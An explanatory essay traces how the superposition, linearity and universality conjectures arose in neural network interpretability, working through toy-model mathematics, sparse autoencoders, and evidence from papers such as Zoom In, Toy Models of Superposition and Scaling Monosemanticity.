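# How superposition, linearity and universality became default assumptions in neural network interpretability

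## What do superposition, linearity and universality claim about neural networks?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute by studying their internal parts. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what they mean. Much of the field starts from three conjectures about networks: that a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activity (linearity), and that different networks learn the same features (universality). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, proposed linearity and universality as speculative claims, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,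 2022) analyzed superposition in very small networks.

### Neurons, directions and circuits

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common textbook choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

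Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, a vector called the residual stream carries information about each word (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word) from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which passes each word's vector through a set of neurons. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus all the outputs added so far. In a language model, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP block.

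Suppose a model must predict the word after "Le chat est". It would help to represent that the text is French and that its subject is a cat. A property of the input that a network represents is called a feature, though researchers disagree about what qualifies. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing firmly to any. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature to be a structure in the network's activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects the behavior associated with it.

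Suppose that "French" lies along one direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed weighted combination of its coordinates, and "cat" lies along another. A neuron could take both as inputs, each with weight 1, and have a bias of −1. Its activation would be max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 when both features are present at strength 1, and zero when only one is. If that neuron's output raises the score of "noir", then the features and the weights connecting them form a circuit. This example is invented, but Olah and colleagues reported circuits in an image model that compute the same AND on visual features, and one that detects cars from their wheels and windows.

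### Polysemantic neurons are an observation, superposition an explanation

Many neurons do not stand for a single feature, which makes neural networks harder to interpret. One neuron that Olah and colleagues examined responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, a term that describes only what researchers see when they collect the inputs that activate a neuron most.

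Superposition is a proposed explanation for why every neuron in a network can take part in several features at once. A network with more features than neurons doesn't have a separate neuron for each feature, but it can represent each feature as its own direction if the directions overlap a little. The features then share neurons.

Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, each on its own neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers the features completely. This is not superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions.

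*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where training favors a polysemantic neuron even though no features overlap. The example is an imaginary network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and data with four features that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network is right about A and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss (the error that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

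Superposition is easily confused with polysemanticity. In *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan (2024) reported that many researchers and grantmakers treated them as the same thing, though he thought superposition probably does cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) conflates superposition with linearity, which it introduces as "also known as the superposition hypothesis". These are separate claims, because a layer with ten features at right angles in ten dimensions satisfies linearity but has no superposition.

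### Three features in two dimensions

A small case, which Shi and colleagues use, shows both how superposition could work and what it costs. Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, and point the features' directions at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$

The layer's state is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The dot product of the state with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. It is calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so a feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and a stray reading, called interference, of cos 120° = −0.5 along each of the other two.

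A ReLU sets both −0.5 readings to zero and leaves the 1 unchanged. This works only if the strengths are never negative and no more than one feature is active at a time.

| Strengths of the three features | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

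When two equally strong features are active, each is read at half its actual strength. If one is half as strong as the other, the weaker one is read as zero. When all three are fully active, their directions cancel and the state is identical to the one with no active features, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is either absent or at strength 1, and each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about three inputs in 10,000, and sharing gives an average squared error of about 0.00015. A layer that stored two features perfectly and always read the third as absent would have an error of 0.01, about 66 times larger. Sharing has the lower error until each feature is active on roughly 46% of inputs. Discussions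 of superposition therefore rely heavily on sparsity, the assumption that any given feature is absent most of the time.

Packing in more features makes the interference harder to remove. With five directions arranged as a regular pentagon, neighbors are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31. When two neighboring features are active, *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a reading of 1.31 instead of the correct 1. Even when only one feature is active, the ReLU no longer removes the neighbors' readings, because they are positive. A negative bias can push them below zero, but it also lowers the correct reading. Two dimensions leave unusually little room, however. A space of n dimensions fits only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, and the layers of a language model have thousands of dimensions. This makes superposition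 mathematically plausible in those layers, but doesn't show that training finds such an arrangement.

### Weak and strong forms

Each conjecture can be about some features in some networks, or about all of them.

| Conjecture | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Some layers of some networks store more features than they have dimensions | All layers of all networks do, and this is what makes neurons polysemantic |
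| Linearity | Some features correspond to directions | All features in all networks do |
| Universality | Some features and circuits recur in some networks | All networks with similar training learn the same features and circuits |

One well-documented case is enough to establish a weak form, and one well-documented exception is enough to defeat a strong one.

For linearity, Barez and colleagues write the strong form as an equation. The network's state $h$ on an input $x$ is approximately a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a strength $\alpha_i$ that depends on the input:

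$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i$

The hypothesis predicts that projecting the network's state onto a feature's direction gives approximately the strength of the feature, and that adding the direction to the state changes the network's behavior in the corresponding way. A feature that the network demonstrably uses, but whose value no single direction represents, would count against the strong form. A feature represented along a curve is the obvious candidate, but definitions of linearity differ. Under the one in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), such a feature would still count as linear as long as it adds to other features and scales with intensity. The weak form would be in doubt only if researchers tested many concepts and found no direction that both predicted a concept and influenced the behavior tied to it.

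Superposition is harder to falsify, because testing it means counting features. A layer with no more features than dimensions would be an exception to the strong form. So would polysemantic neurons in a network with more than enough dimensions for its features. To count against the weak form, researchers would have to find that features fit within the available dimensions in layer after layer, without exception. Both tests need a rule for what counts as a feature, since even a two-dimensional plane contains any number of directions. Shi and colleagues therefore require both that the directions overlap and that a single method can recover every feature's strength to a stated accuracy. Their definition assumes that the features it covers are linear, so it excludes any concept without its own direction. Superposition needs only the weak form of linearity, and universality could be true or false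 regardless of whether the other two hold.

The strong form of universality fails if two networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn different features. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested this in small networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups, for instance to work out the result of shuffling five objects twice. The networks consistently used one general algorithm, but that algorithm can run on any of several building blocks, and which ones a network learned varied from run to run. The paper therefore defines weak universality a little differently from the table, as common principles with a somewhat arbitrary implementation in each network. Networks that solved the same task with unrelated algorithms would count against weak universality too.

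### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network keeps its features in superposition, inspecting neurons one by one will not reveal them, so researchers need another way to find the features' directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler model that researchers train on the network's activations. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and approximately reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them.

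The work happens in two steps. An encoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every dictionary entry, using a linear map followed by a ReLU, so that most strengths can be exactly zero. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector $b$:

$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$

Training adjusts both steps to minimize a loss with two terms, averaged over a large collection of activations:

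$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the strengths, and researchers set $\lambda$ to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Counting the active entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. Researchers also usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long.

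The three-feature layer shows why the penalty matters. An SAE trained on that layer receives only unlabeled points in a plane. If its dictionary contained the four directions along the axes, it could rebuild the state for feature 2, (−0.5, 0.87), using two entries with a total strength of 1.37. A dictionary containing $w_2$ needs only one entry at strength 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the state perfectly, so training favors the one that matches the features only because its penalty is lower.

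Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. Papers commonly call such entries "features". That name implies more than the evidence shows, because researchers choose the dictionary's size in advance (Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072), so the number of entries is not a count of what the network represents. Barez and colleagues add that methods of this kind can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

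### Probing, ablation and steering

A direction may look meaningful without affecting what the network does, so researchers test for an effect, mostly with three kinds of experiment.

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property such as "this text is French" from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random weights. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, either. For example, if two independent features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, the best linear probe explains only half the variation in each, however rare they are, but a ReLU readout recovers them almost perfectly when they are rare.

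Ablation means removing a component, typically by setting it to zero or to its average, and measuring how performance changes. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ablating one neuron that detected French text raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. This suggests that a neuron can detect a feature well and still have little effect on the model's performance. Chughtai and colleagues found that removing the parts their proposed algorithm needed destroyed performance, while removing the parts they had classed as noise did no harm and often helped.

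Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the network's state while it runs. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can make a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. This is evidence that the direction affects behavior, but, as Barez and colleagues caution, it does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

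Because experiments differ in what they can support, we can grade the assumptions on a rough scale. An assumption is *tested* if researchers have run an experiment that could have gone against it, on trained networks of the kind it is about, even if it failed the test. It is *partly tested* if the experiments cover only part of it, such as the weak form but not the strong, toy networks but not language models, or the presence of information but not its use. It is *inherited* if later work takes it from earlier work without testing it. Each grade applies to a particular form of a claim, so "some features are directions" and "all features are directions" may well deserve different grades. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) observes that much interpretability work assumes linearity, often informally or implicitly. Such work doesn't change the assumption's grade.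 For example, using an SAE doesn't test linearity, because an SAE returns a list of directions whether or not the network's features are directions.

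## How sure were the researchers who first proposed them?

Chris Olah co-wrote the two texts that brought the conjectures into interpretability research, *Zoom In* (OpenAI, March 2020) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (a team mostly at Anthropic, September 2022). The authors were much surer of some than of others, and parts of all three conjectures had precedents.

### Distributed representations and word senses

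The simplest way for a network to represent a set of things is to give each thing its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and remarked that many people assumed it was the best way to use parallel hardware. They contrasted it with schemes in which units and things do not match one to one. Their chapter appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume collection on models in which many simple units work at once. The second volume includes a chapter by Paul Smolensky on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models.

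"Distributed" has more than one meaning, and only one of them amounts to superposition. Elhage and colleagues borrowed an example with sixteen items, each combining one of four shapes with one of four colors. A local code needs sixteen neurons, including one for red triangles. A network could instead use four neurons for shape and four for color, so that a red triangle activates one of each. That code is distributed, but every feature still has its own neuron. The network could also number the items from 0 to 15 and write each number in binary across four neurons. This code is superposition, since it fits sixteen items into four dimensions, but it fails when two items appear together, because items 1 (0001) and 2 (0010) add up to 0011, the code for item 3. Elhage and colleagues therefore put the chance that features occur together at the center of their account, an emphasis they had not seen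 in the neuroscience they knew.

A closer precedent comes from research on word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns for words from the other words around them. Each spelling gets one vector, even "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that this vector, $t$, is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ that the three senses would have had as separate words:

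$t \approx a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + a_3 s_3$

They proved this for an idealized model of text generation, in which a hidden topic makes some words more likely than others. In that model, a word's vector depends linearly on the average of its contexts, so if 70% of the uses of "tie" concern clothing, the clothing sense gets a weight of 0.7 in its vector.

Arora and colleagues then tested the prediction on real embeddings. They picked random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of either word with a single made-up one, which then had two known senses. They retrained the embeddings and compared each new vector with the predicted sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and usually close to 0 for unrelated vectors in 300 dimensions. With ten merged pairs, the average similarity was 0.91 for GloVe, a standard embedding method. With 30,000 pairs, which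 covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

They also looked for the senses directly with sparse coding, which, much like an SAE, expresses each vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. They settled on about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space, with at most five per word. The five for "tie" related to clothing, league seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers, the last of which was a mistake.

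This is good evidence that vectors can hold several meanings as a sum. But the senses of "tie" share a vector because they share a spelling, while superposition is supposed to happen because a network has too few dimensions for its features. The historical connection is also weaker than the resemblance suggests. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged close connections to distributed codes and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, but they traced their hypothesis to polysemantic neurons. The PDF version of their paper cites neither Smolensky nor Arora and colleagues.

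### Three claims, and a warning from cell biology

Olah and colleagues presented their position under the heading "Three Speculative Claims". The first claim was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits. The third, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They added that people could rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

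Olah and colleagues modeled this list on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong", as Olah and colleagues put it. They used the comparison to argue that stating a strong version of an idea can be worthwhile even if it may prove false.

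The researchers also presented the claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice about useful ways to understand them. Such advice can stay useful while the statement behind it remains untested, so a conjecture can become a working assumption without anyone deciding that it is true.

The three claims only partly match the three conjectures. Linearity takes up one short sentence of the claim about features. Superposition comes up later, as an explanation for something odd in one circuit, and is not one of the claims.

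### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The most careful evidence in *Zoom In* concerns a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves.

| Argument | What Olah and colleagues reported |
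|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimizing an image to activate the neuron reliably produces curves |
| Dataset examples | The photographs that activate it most show curves at the expected angle, while moderate activations go with poorer or tilted curves |
| Synthetic examples | It responds to artificial curves near its angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, the neuron gradually stops responding and the next one in the family starts |
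| Implementation | The weights leading into the neuron contain a readable method for detecting curves |
| Use | Later neurons that rely on it detect things like circles and spirals |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that a person sets by hand, following the same method, imitate the neuron to a significant degree |

These arguments support one another because each could be wrong for a different reason. Photographs that activate a neuron might share some property other than curves, but that would not explain why an optimized image also shows curves, or why a hand-coded version of the neuron works. Olah and colleagues still allowed that a rare second kind of input might activate the neurons, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

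They said the same seven methods, with some adjustment, also work for high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. For a neuron that detects dog heads from any angle, some of the methods took too much effort, so they relied on feature visualization and dataset examples. They reported that thousands of hours of such work had convinced them that the typical neuron is understandable, but noted that many other researchers were deeply skeptical.

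Little of this bears on linearity. A single neuron is already a direction, so a neuron that detects curves establishes the weak form of the hypothesis for that network, that some features correspond to directions. But studying neurons one at a time can only turn up features of this kind. To test the strong form, Olah and colleagues would have had to look for features that the network uses but that don't correspond to any direction, and *Zoom In* describes no such search.

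The claim about circuits rested on a few worked examples. The positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one at the same angle form a curve, so the later neuron is excited by a matching piece of curve at each point. A larger circuit spans four layers and handles dog heads facing left and right in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other and then merge. Olah and colleagues argued that such accounts are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They left the experiment of changing the dog-head circuit's weights to a future article.

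### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization suggested that it was not detecting something cats and cars have in common, such as a rounded shape, because the optimized images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to understanding circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

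Their explanation came from a different part of the network, a middle layer of InceptionV1 in which one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron, and the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with others, Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and they named the phenomenon superposition. They believed it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer could still separate the two signals.

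The circuit supports only part of that explanation. It shows one feature moving from a dedicated neuron to shared ones. It does not show that the second layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which is what superposition later came to mean, or that the network would have performed worse with a separate car neuron. Neurons can share features even when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them, as happens when features are rotated relative to the neurons. Olah and colleagues also did not report recovering the car signal from the dog neurons.

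They were accordingly cautious in places, writing that polysemantic neurons "seem to result from" superposition, "presumably" to fit more features into a limited number of neurons. Elsewhere they were less cautious, listing superposition among the patterns they had seen "over and over" in InceptionV1 and other models, though they gave only this circuit as an example. Researchers reexamined the circuit in 2026.

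### "Anecdotal" evidence for universality

Olah and colleagues said they did not have the evidence they wanted for universality. Ideally, researchers would characterize several features in detail, show that the same features form in many networks, and check that the same weights connect them. Earlier work on convergent learning had found correlated neurons in different networks, but correlation is a weak test because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often respond to the same photographs.

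The researchers who proposed universality called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image networks with different layouts, in networks trained on photographs of places rather than objects, and in simple networks that they trained from scratch. Both features come from the early layers of image models, and the evidence included no high-level features, language models or comparisons of circuits. The researchers thought universality was "likely true", but said more work was needed to establish whether these features were the exception or the rule.

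They also considered what would happen if they were wrong. Without meaningful features or circuits, their program would have had nothing to study. Without universality it could continue, but researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these didn't change every year. If universality held in its strongest form, they could hope to compile something like a periodic table of visual features. Universality, the claim with the least evidence, therefore determined how much researchers could learn about other networks by studying one.

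### A network small enough to check

In 2020, researchers had a name for superposition but had not demonstrated it. Two and a half years later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown it in a neural network. Superposition is hard to show because nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so nobody can count them. They instead invented the features, trained a very small network on them, and looked at how it stored them.

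The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that stores feature $i$. Each entry of $W^T W$ is the dot product of two of these directions, so the off-diagonal entries are the interference between features. The three-spoked wheel is one possible $W$, with $n = 3$, $m = 2$ and a bias of zero, but here training chooses the directions.

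Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$

A feature's importance represents how much it would help a real network with its task. If features are common, the trained network stores only the $m$ most important ones, at right angles to each other, and ignores the rest. As features become rarer, it stores more of them than it has dimensions. With five features in two dimensions, the network stored two when all features were always present, four when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged in a pentagon, at 90%.

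Without the ReLU, superposition never pays, however sparse the features are. The reason is clearest when exactly one feature is active, at strength 1. The loss, summed over the possible choices of that feature, is then

$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference. Without the ReLU, positive and negative overlaps both add to this loss. With it, the second sum includes only overlaps that are still positive after the bias is added. The formula leaves out inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

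### The phase change

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature or store both in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. Storing both works perfectly unless both features are active at once, when the weaker one's output is zero and the stronger one's is reduced by the weaker one's value. Each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$. The first has importance 1, and the second has importance $r \le 1$. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its average gives a loss of $r(p/3 - p^2/4)$, while storing both gives $(1 + r)p^2/6$.

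| Importance of second feature | Each feature active on | Loss from dropping it | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of inputs | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 10% of inputs | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 50% of inputs | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 10% of inputs | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

When two features are equally important, storing both is better if each is active on less than about 57% of inputs. If the second is a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16%. At the threshold, the better solution switches abruptly from not representing the second feature to representing it fully. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. They found it in calculations of this kind and in trained networks, training ten for each combination of sparsity and importance.

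Outside researchers replicated the basic superposition results before publication, though two of them also found complications. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the boundaries between phases look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, without the bias, and found that in some regions the best weights shift gradually rather than jump. McGrath also found another solution in which both features point the same way, so the network's output doesn't distinguish them.

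### Triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra

When Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 dimensions, the directions fell into regular shapes. To measure this, they defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. For the three-spoked wheel, each feature's share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. As sparsity varied, these shares clustered at particular fractions instead of changing smoothly.

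| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Most of the network's space divides into small groups of this kind, at right angles to one another, so features interfere only within their own group. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern looked "too elegant to be true" and probably came partly from the toy setup. Real features differ in importance and often occur together. In further experiments, features that occur together tended to end up at right angles, while those that never do tended to point in opposite directions. When space was short, training sometimes merged two correlated features into one. These results fit the idea that cars and dogs can share neurons because they rarely appear in the same photograph,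 but the experiments did not test the car circuit.

The basic toy network also has no neurons in its middle layer, because that layer applies no activation function. To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a different network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would cover only 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when features were common, but when features were active on 0.1% of inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Networks can therefore do some computation in superposition, as well as store features that way.

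### What the toy models left open

Elhage and colleagues' experiments on toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition if a network has fewer dimensions than useful features, those features are sparse, and a nonlinearity can filter out interference. The researchers chose the features and their sparsity, and argued that both were realistic. For example, most words in a text don't refer to any given person, and a language model may have information about more people than it has neurons. They wrote in their summary that "Superposition is a real, observed phenomenon", but that line is in a list of results about toy models. Just below the list, they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

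Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition occurs in real networks because their toy results agreed with what researchers had already seen. Real networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature. Polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are plausibly rarer, and are very common in the first MLP layer of language models. But polysemanticity has other possible causes, and Elhage and colleagues knew of all these observations before they built the models. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks and were much less sure about the geometry. They left open whether any statistical test could detect superposition, whether it would disappear in large enough networks, and how anyone could tell if the toy models were realistic. By the end of 2022, researchers had demonstrated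 superposition in toy networks but not in the image and language models it was meant to explain. They continued to use toy models for such questions, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* to study weights that arise only from interference.

The toy models do not test linearity, because the equation $h = Wx$ stores every feature along a direction by construction. Elhage and colleagues said that linearity "isn't a trivial claim", and supported it with word analogies, interpretable neurons and the theoretical argument that a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. A nonlinear code would take extra layers to unpack. They also described a nonlinear code that packs two numbers into one by rounding the first to a few levels and using the second to fill the gaps between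 them. Even a rough version stored common features more accurately than a linear code did. They suspected that large networks rarely use such codes, because they seem hard to learn and use up neurons, but called for further experiments.

In 2020 the evidence for universality was anecdotal, but in 2022 Elhage and colleagues listed universality among the "empirical phenomena" that motivated their work, citing *Zoom In* as one of three sources. They claimed only that many analogous neurons turn up in different networks, which *Zoom In* does support. A reader who saw only the heading could think they were claiming more.

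Elhage and colleagues made plans before they had an answer about real networks. They hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and so rule out certain dangerous behaviors, and they saw superposition as the main obstacle. They proposed to train models without it, to find the hidden directions in "a regular model, which has superposition", or to combine the two. Researchers soon used sparse autoencoders to search for the hidden directions.

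## How did the conjectures become the field's default framing?

In 2022, researchers argued for superposition. By 2026, many papers and tutorials assumed it from the start and used it to explain something else, introducing it with "because" rather than calling it a hypothesis.

### A design choice in *Towards Monosemanticity*

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described their attempts to train models without superposition and to find the hidden directions in ordinary models. To remove superposition, they even trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable, because a single neuron could respond to several unrelated things.

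Polysemantic neurons were the main evidence for superposition in ordinary networks, and here they appeared in trained networks that couldn't have it. Ordinary networks may still have superposition, but polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they had seemed.

The search for hidden directions went better. SAEs belong to an older family of methods called dictionary learning, and Bricken and colleagues first tried several of the classic ones. They settled on SAEs partly because SAEs can handle billions of examples, and partly because they feared the other methods were too powerful. Recovering many sparse features exactly from a few measurements is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, so a network is surely not doing it. A powerful method might therefore find features in the activations that the network itself can't recover. An SAE is structured much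 like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the network is.

Bricken and colleagues first described superposition as "one potential cause" of polysemanticity. A little later, they explained why their dictionaries had more entries than the layer had neurons: "This is because we believe that the MLP layer likely uses superposition". They still hedged the claim with "believe" and "likely", but they were now using it to justify how they designed their tool.

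Linearity became an assumption in a similar way. Bricken and colleagues cited "significant empirical evidence", mostly from word embeddings and single neurons, that networks have interpretable directions. They reasoned that if directions are interpretable, it is natural to expect a basic set from which the more complex ones are made. They then wrote the layer's whole activation vector as approximately a sum of such directions. This equation is close to the strong form of linearity for that layer, though the evidence they cited supports the weak form.

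"Towards Monosemanticity" judged a dictionary by whether people could tell when each entry was active, whether the entry's effects on the output fitted that interpretation, and how much of what the layer does the entries explained. The paper also reports an unsuccessful search for a single number that would show whether a sparse autoencoder was working. Its criteria measure how useful a dictionary is, and a dictionary could meet them all even if the layer had no more features than dimensions.

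Bricken and colleagues took an "agnostic position" on whether networks really consist of features or features are just a convenient description. They leaned toward the first view because they had found similar features in different models. In 2020, universality had been the claim with the least evidence, but three years later they were using it to support the idea that features are real.

### From 4,096 entries to 34 million

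Critics worried that a method that worked on a one-layer model might not work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They based their approach on linearity and superposition, writing that "if one believes these hypotheses, the natural approach" is dictionary learning. This wording leaves readers free to reject the hypotheses, but the experiments that follow assume them. They referred readers to the background section of *Toy Models of Superposition* for an introduction to both hypotheses.

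They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. To decide how large a dictionary to train and for how long, they measured how the SAE's loss fell as they used more computing power, and extrapolated. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were not active on any token in a sample of 10 million.

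Many of the entries that did become active were easy to interpret. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. To check these interpretations, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade from 0 to 3 how well each activating text matched the description. When they steered the model by raising an entry for insecure code to five times its normal maximum, it wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. For comparison, they made directions more simply, by subtracting the model's activations on a few contrasting examples. They could not interpret those directions, and in most cases could not steer with them.

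This is strong evidence for the weak form of linearity in a large language model, because some directions both track a concept and change the related behavior. The evidence for superposition is less clear. Almost 12 million entries in the largest dictionary were active at least once. If even a small share of them are separate features that the model uses, the layer has many more features than dimensions. But Templeton and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary. They had no estimate of how many features the model has, and they did not know how they would tell whether they had found them all.

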